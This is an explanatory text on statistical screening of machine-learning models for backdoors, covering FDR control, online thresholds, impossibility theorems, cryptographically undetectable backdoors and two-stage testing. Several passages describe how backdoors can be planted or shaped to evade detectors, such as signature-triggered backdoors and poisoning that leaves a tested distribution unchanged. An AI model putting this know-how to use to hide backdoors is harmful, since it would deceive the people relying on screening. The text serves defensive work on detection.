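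Liu and Zhang count all 92 flags as false alarms, but they assumed that the public LoRAs were clean. The excess over 10% is less than one standard error, so it could easily be chance, but it would also fit a backdoor prevalence of about 1%. And 140 of the 200 references were also public LoRAs, so if backdoors were common among public LoRAs, they would have raised the threshold and made backdoored LoRAs harder to flag. A flag rate near the stated false-positive rate is therefore weak evidence of how common backdoors are.

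### Screening a batch of models

A tester with 10,000 clean models and a threshold of 0.05 should expect 500 false alarms. A Bonferroni correction across the models would make even one false alarm unlikely, but each flag would require a p-value of at most 0.000005. Someone who plans to investigate the flagged models can usually accept some false alarms if they are a small share of the flags.

The false discovery rate (FDR) measures this. It is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged models, counting the share as zero when there are no flags. Benjamini and Hochberg introduced the standard way to control it in 1995:

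1. Sort the m models' p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Choose the false discovery rate to allow, q.
3. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/m.
4. Flag the k models with the smallest p-values.

Here is the procedure for ten models with q = 0.10:

| Rank k | p-value | kq/m | At or below? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.03 | no |
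| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 | yes |
| 5 | 0.070 | 0.05 | no |
| 6 | 0.150 | 0.06 | no |
| 7 | 0.280 | 0.07 | no |
| 8 | 0.440 | 0.08 | no |
| 9 | 0.670 | 0.09 | no |
| 10 | 0.910 | 0.10 | no |

The largest k that qualifies is 4, so the tester flags the first four models. This includes the third, although its p-value is slightly above its threshold. Bonferroni at 0.10 would flag only the first two, and uncorrected tests at 0.10 would flag five.

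The guarantee holds if the p-values are independent. In 2001 Benjamini and Yekutieli extended it to a form of positive dependence and showed that it holds under any dependence if q is divided by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. That divisor is about 2.9 for m = 10 models and 9.8 for m = 10,000.

Rank p-values from one shared reference set are dependent, but Bates and colleagues proved that they have the required positive dependence. The guarantee again holds on average over the reference sets the tester might have drawn. In their simulations with q = 0.10, ordinary rank p-values needed very large reference sets to keep the false discovery rate below the limit for nearly every set. Their adjusted p-values kept the rate below the limit for at least 90% of sets.

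If a tester gives some reference models more weight because they resemble the suspects more closely, the guarantee is no longer exact. *Almost Controlled* (2026) gives an example with eight suspects and q = 0.10 in which the false discovery rate is about 0.10 + 0.188/√n for n references. With 400 references, that is 0.109.

Even with an FDR of 10%, far fewer than 90% of all flags may be right in the long run. Suppose one model in 1,000 is backdoored and the tester screens batches of 100. About 905 of every 1,000 batches then contain no backdoored model. With independent p-values, the procedure raises at least one false flag in 10% of these clean batches, or about 90 of them. The 1,000 batches contain only about 100 backdoored models, so even if the test found them all, only about half of its flags would be right. Pooling the models into one large batch avoids this problem if the p-values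 are fine enough.

### When no discovery is possible

With few reference models they are not. The smallest possible rank p-value with n references is 1/(n + 1), so the procedure can flag k models only if

1/(n + 1) ≤ kq/m, or k ≥ m / [q(n + 1)].

Suppose the tester screens 1,000 models with 99 references and q = 0.10. Then k must be at least 100. If the batch contains ten backdoored models and all ten score above every reference, each gets a p-value of 0.01. About ten clean models will get the same value by chance. That makes about 20 models at 0.01, far short of the 100 needed, so the procedure almost always flags nothing.

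*Beyond Validity* (2026) points out that this limit restricts every scoring method, even one that separates clean from backdoored models perfectly. In the example, the tester would need 999 references to flag only the ten backdoored models, and 9,999 to flag only one.

### Models that arrive one at a time

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs all the p-values at once, but a company may have to decide on each model as it arrives. Online procedures set a threshold for each new model using only the earlier results. A simple one is LOND, proposed by Javanmard and Montanari in 2015. The tester chooses a sequence of levels that add up to q, one for each model. Each model's threshold is its level multiplied by one plus the number of flags so far. With independent p-values, this keeps the false discovery rate at or below q.

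For example, with q = 0.10 the levels could be 0.0608/t² for the t-th model. The tester flags the first model if its p-value is at most 0.061, and the second if its p-value is at most 0.015. If there have been no flags by then, the threshold is 0.0006 for the tenth model and 0.000006 for the hundredth. Each flag raises the later thresholds, because the tester can accept more false alarms when there are more discoveries.

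With 99 references, a tester who has flagged neither of the first two models can never flag another, because the third threshold is already below 0.01, the smallest p-value that 99 references can give. A sequence that falls more slowly only delays this, because thresholds that add up to 0.10 must eventually drop below any fixed minimum. Flagging a model at the hundredth threshold above would take more than 160,000 references. For most testers, it is more practical to use a fixed threshold with a known number of expected false alarms, followed by a second test.

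### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule also gives the probability that a model that passes the test is backdoored. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, a pass on a test with 95% power and a 5% false-positive rate lowers the probability to about 1 in 19,000. With 20% power and the same false-positive rate, a pass lowers it only to about 1 in 1,200.

Controlling the false-positive rate doesn't guarantee power, since a tester could do it by flagging models at random at the chosen rate. Power must be measured on backdoored models, and the result applies only to attacks like those in the experiment. In Liu and Zhang's tests, the detection rate was 100% for five of the seven attack settings but 80% for one of the others. The rate for a new attack could be well below 80%.

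Users may still think a pass means the model is safe. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) warns that when a file scanner finds nothing, the labels shown on model hubs can create a false sense of security. It recommends treating scanners only as a first line of defence.

### Why no test detects every backdoor

Pichler and colleagues prove that nobody can design a detector that works against all attacks, under the following definition of the problem:

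1. Clean training examples come from a distribution P₀. An attacker may replace a share γ of the N examples with examples from another distribution, P_b.
2. Somebody trains a model on the result in the ordinary way.
3. A fair coin decides whether the detector receives a model trained on clean or on poisoned data. The detector also receives some extra clean examples.
4. The detector's risk is its probability of giving the wrong answer, which is the average of its false-positive rate and its miss rate. Guessing has a risk of ½.

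A detector has error ε if its risk is at most ε for every allowed pair of P₀ and P_b. The distributions in an allowed pair are far apart, with a total variation distance of at least 1 − β. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, so it is 1 for distributions that never produce the same example.

The result depends on the size of the "alphabet", the set of all possible training examples. If the alphabet is infinite, no detector can guarantee a risk below ½. If it has K members and K is large, guaranteeing an error of ε requires at least roughly √(βK · ln(1/(2ε))) training examples.

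The proof assumes that the detector is given both the training data and the exact P₀, which is more information than it would have in practice. If a detector fails even with that information, one that is given only the trained model must fail too.

Suppose P₀ is uniform over all K possible examples. The attacker secretly lists a small fraction β of them, chosen at random, and draws every poisoned example at random from that list, so P_b is very different from P₀. If the list is much longer than N², the poisoned examples will almost certainly include no repeats, just as a small group of people rarely share a birthday. Without repeats, random picks from a random list look exactly like random picks from all K examples. The detector has no access to the list, so its average performance over all possible lists is hardly better than guessing, and it must do at least that badly on some list.

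Pichler and colleagues calculate the minimum number of training examples for ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001:

| Dataset | Possible examples | Training examples needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | 10^6.35 | 10 |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | 10^13.5 | 10^5 |
| Adult (census records) | 10^21.9 | 10^9 |
| Handwritten digits, black and white | 2^784 | 10^116 |
| CIFAR-10 | 256^3,072 | 10^3,697 |

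CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a universal detector for it is impossible. Only the smallest tabular datasets come close to meeting the requirement.

The theorem shows that every detector has some attack that beats it, but the attack may differ from one detector to another. The paper stresses that detection can still work in specific settings. The proof uses an unnatural case in which every possible image is equally likely, so nearly all images look like static. The definition requires poisoned examples to differ from clean ones but not to plant a working trigger, so the attack in the proof may not be a useful backdoor.

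A smaller example in the paper more closely resembles a real attack. The detector projects two-dimensional data onto one direction and tests whether the projected data has the expected distribution. An attacker who knows the direction shifts half of the 150 training points and flips their labels, without changing the distribution the detector checks. The poisoned data moves the classifier's decision boundary, but the test gives a p-value of 0.24. An attacker who knew that a buyer counts classes on noise images could likewise try to train a model whose counts look normal.

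**The positive result.** A detector with error ε exists whenever

ε > 2K · exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)²/K²).

The detector compares the frequency of each possible example in the training data with its probability under P₀, and flags the dataset if the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least γ(1 − β)/2. With ten possible examples, 10% poisoning and β = 0.001, about 26,500 training examples are enough for an error of 0.1. With 1,000 possible examples, the formula gives nearly 500 million. The detector needs the training data and the exact clean distribution, so it wouldn't help a buyer who receives only a finished model.

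### Backdoors protected by cryptography

The theorem about universal detectors does not establish whether a single backdoor could escape all practical tests. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows that one could, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

Their first construction can turn any model into a backdoored one using a digital signature scheme, in which the holder of a secret key can produce signatures that anyone can check but nobody else can forge. Roughly, the backdoored model checks whether the input contains a valid signature, and gives the attacker's chosen output only if it does. A tester without the key has practically no chance of finding an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

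The backdoored model and the original give the same answers on any query set the tester can realistically produce, so a test that counts classes flags them equally often. Its power against this backdoor therefore equals its false-positive rate on models like the original, however many queries or reference models it uses.

This construction hides the backdoor only from somebody who can query the model but not inspect it. The second construction also hides it from somebody who has the weights and the training data, but it works only for certain algorithms that learn from randomly generated features. The attacker follows the prescribed algorithm and tampers only with its random numbers. The result does not cover ordinary training of deep networks.

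An attacker who can only poison training data can't get the same protection. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers whose secret rule for recognising triggers enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples could recover it by running the same training procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the model won't learn it either, and the attack fails. Experiments on four language models fitted this argument. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret key was easy, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

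But this defender already has examples of the trigger, which a screener usually lacks. Kaneko also distinguishes recovering the rule from detecting that a backdoor exists, and proves nothing about detection. Cryptographic hiding is possible in principle for a supplier who controls the whole training process, but not for an outsider who slips mislabelled pictures into a dataset.

### Setting the threshold from costs

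Since neither a flag nor a pass is conclusive, the threshold should depend on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Let q now be the probability that a model is backdoored, given its test result. Accepting the model has an expected cost of q × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a missed backdoor. Rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false alarm. Rejection is cheaper if

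q > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a false alarm costs $1,000 and a missed backdoor costs $100,000, the tester should reject any model whose probability of having a backdoor, q, is above about 1%. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, a flag from the test with 95% power and a 5% false-positive rate raises q to 1.9%. The tester should therefore reject flagged models, even though 98% of them are clean.

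A flag from this test multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 0.95/0.05 = 19. With these costs, the tester should reject a flagged model whenever the prevalence is above about 1 in 1,900. The tester therefore doesn't need to know the exact prevalence, only whether it is above that figure, though even that may be hard to judge.

The same reasoning can choose between thresholds. Liu and Zhang report results for three:

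| Percentile of reference scores | Backdoored LoRAs flagged | Public LoRAs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 85th | 96.67% | 14.52% |
| 90th | 96.55% | 10.95% |
| 95th | 84.29% | 5.24% |

If the prevalence is 1 in 1,000, the public LoRAs are clean and attackers use the seven attack settings equally often, the best choice depends on the ratio of the two costs:

- **Below about 62**, it is cheapest to accept every LoRA without screening.
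- **From 62 to about 470**, the 95th percentile is best.
- **From 470 to about 26,000**, the 90th percentile is best.
- **Above 26,000**, it is cheapest to treat every LoRA as suspect.

The 85th percentile is never the best choice. Compared with the 90th, it catches one more of the 840 backdoored LoRAs but flags 30 more of the public LoRAs.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the tester does with a flag. Running another test may cost a few dollars, while accusing a supplier of sabotage could end a business relationship. The tester should therefore use a looser threshold to order more tests than to reject a model or accuse a supplier.

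### A cheap test followed by an expensive one

Further testing is often the best response to a flag. TrojAI produced two kinds of detector that could be used in sequence. According to Reese and colleagues, analysing a model's weights is fast and takes little computing power, but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that activates the backdoor, needs much more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach in the contests.

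Suppose the first test is a class count with 95% power and a 5% false-positive rate, and the second is a trigger search with 90% power and a 2% false-positive rate. The tester rejects a model only if both tests flag it, so only models flagged by the count need a trigger search. If ten of 10,000 models are backdoored, the count flags about 509. At ten minutes per search, searching those takes about 85 hours, compared with 1,667 hours for all 10,000.

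If the two tests make independent errors, the combined false-positive rate is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1% and the combined power is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. But detectors often go wrong on the same clean models. With a correlation r between the two results on clean models, the share that fails both tests is

0.05 × 0.02 + r × √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.02 × 0.98).

The same formula with the two powers applies to backdoored models. The results for the 10,000 models are:

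| Relationship between the tests | Combined FPR | Combined power | Correct flags | False alarms | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test alone | 5% | 95% | 9.5 | 500 | 1.9% |
| Independent | 0.10% | 85.5% | 8.6 | 10 | 46% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 1.0% | 87.5% | 8.7 | 101 | 7.9% |
| Second test flags only models that the first flags | 2% | 90% | 9.0 | 200 | 4.3% |

Two modestly correlated tests produce ten times as many false alarms as two independent tests, so the second test should use a different kind of evidence rather than another count on fresh noise images.

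In the example, the second test's 2% false-positive rate is for clean models in general, but the tester runs it only on models that the first test flagged. If the two tests' false positives have a correlation of 0.3, the second test would wrongly flag about 20% of the clean models that reach it. To measure this rate directly, the tester has to run the second test on clean models that the first one flagged. If the first test flags 5% of clean models, finding 59 such models would require screening about 1,200.

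Companies that scan for malicious files already work in two stages. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* describes scanners that first find models that run code when loaded, followed by a second analysis that decides whether the code is harmful. JFrog says its approach removes 96% of the false positives from scanners on Hugging Face. If a second stage removed 96% of the false alarms among the 565 flags in Ali and Case's sample and kept all eight malicious models, 22 false alarms would remain and about 26% of the remaining flags would be correct.

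The first threshold should be loose, because a backdoored model that passes the first test never reaches the second. How loose depends on the cost of the second test. If each missed backdoor loses $100,000, running the trigger search on a flagged model prevents an expected loss of 0.0187 × 0.90 × $100,000, or about $1,700. For a model that passed the count, the figure is about $5. A $50 search is therefore worth running on the flagged model but not on the one that passed, unless the attacker may have designed the backdoor to pass the count. In that case a pass barely changes the probability of a backdoor, which stays near 1 in 1,000, and the search prevents an expected loss of about $90, enough to justify running it on every model.
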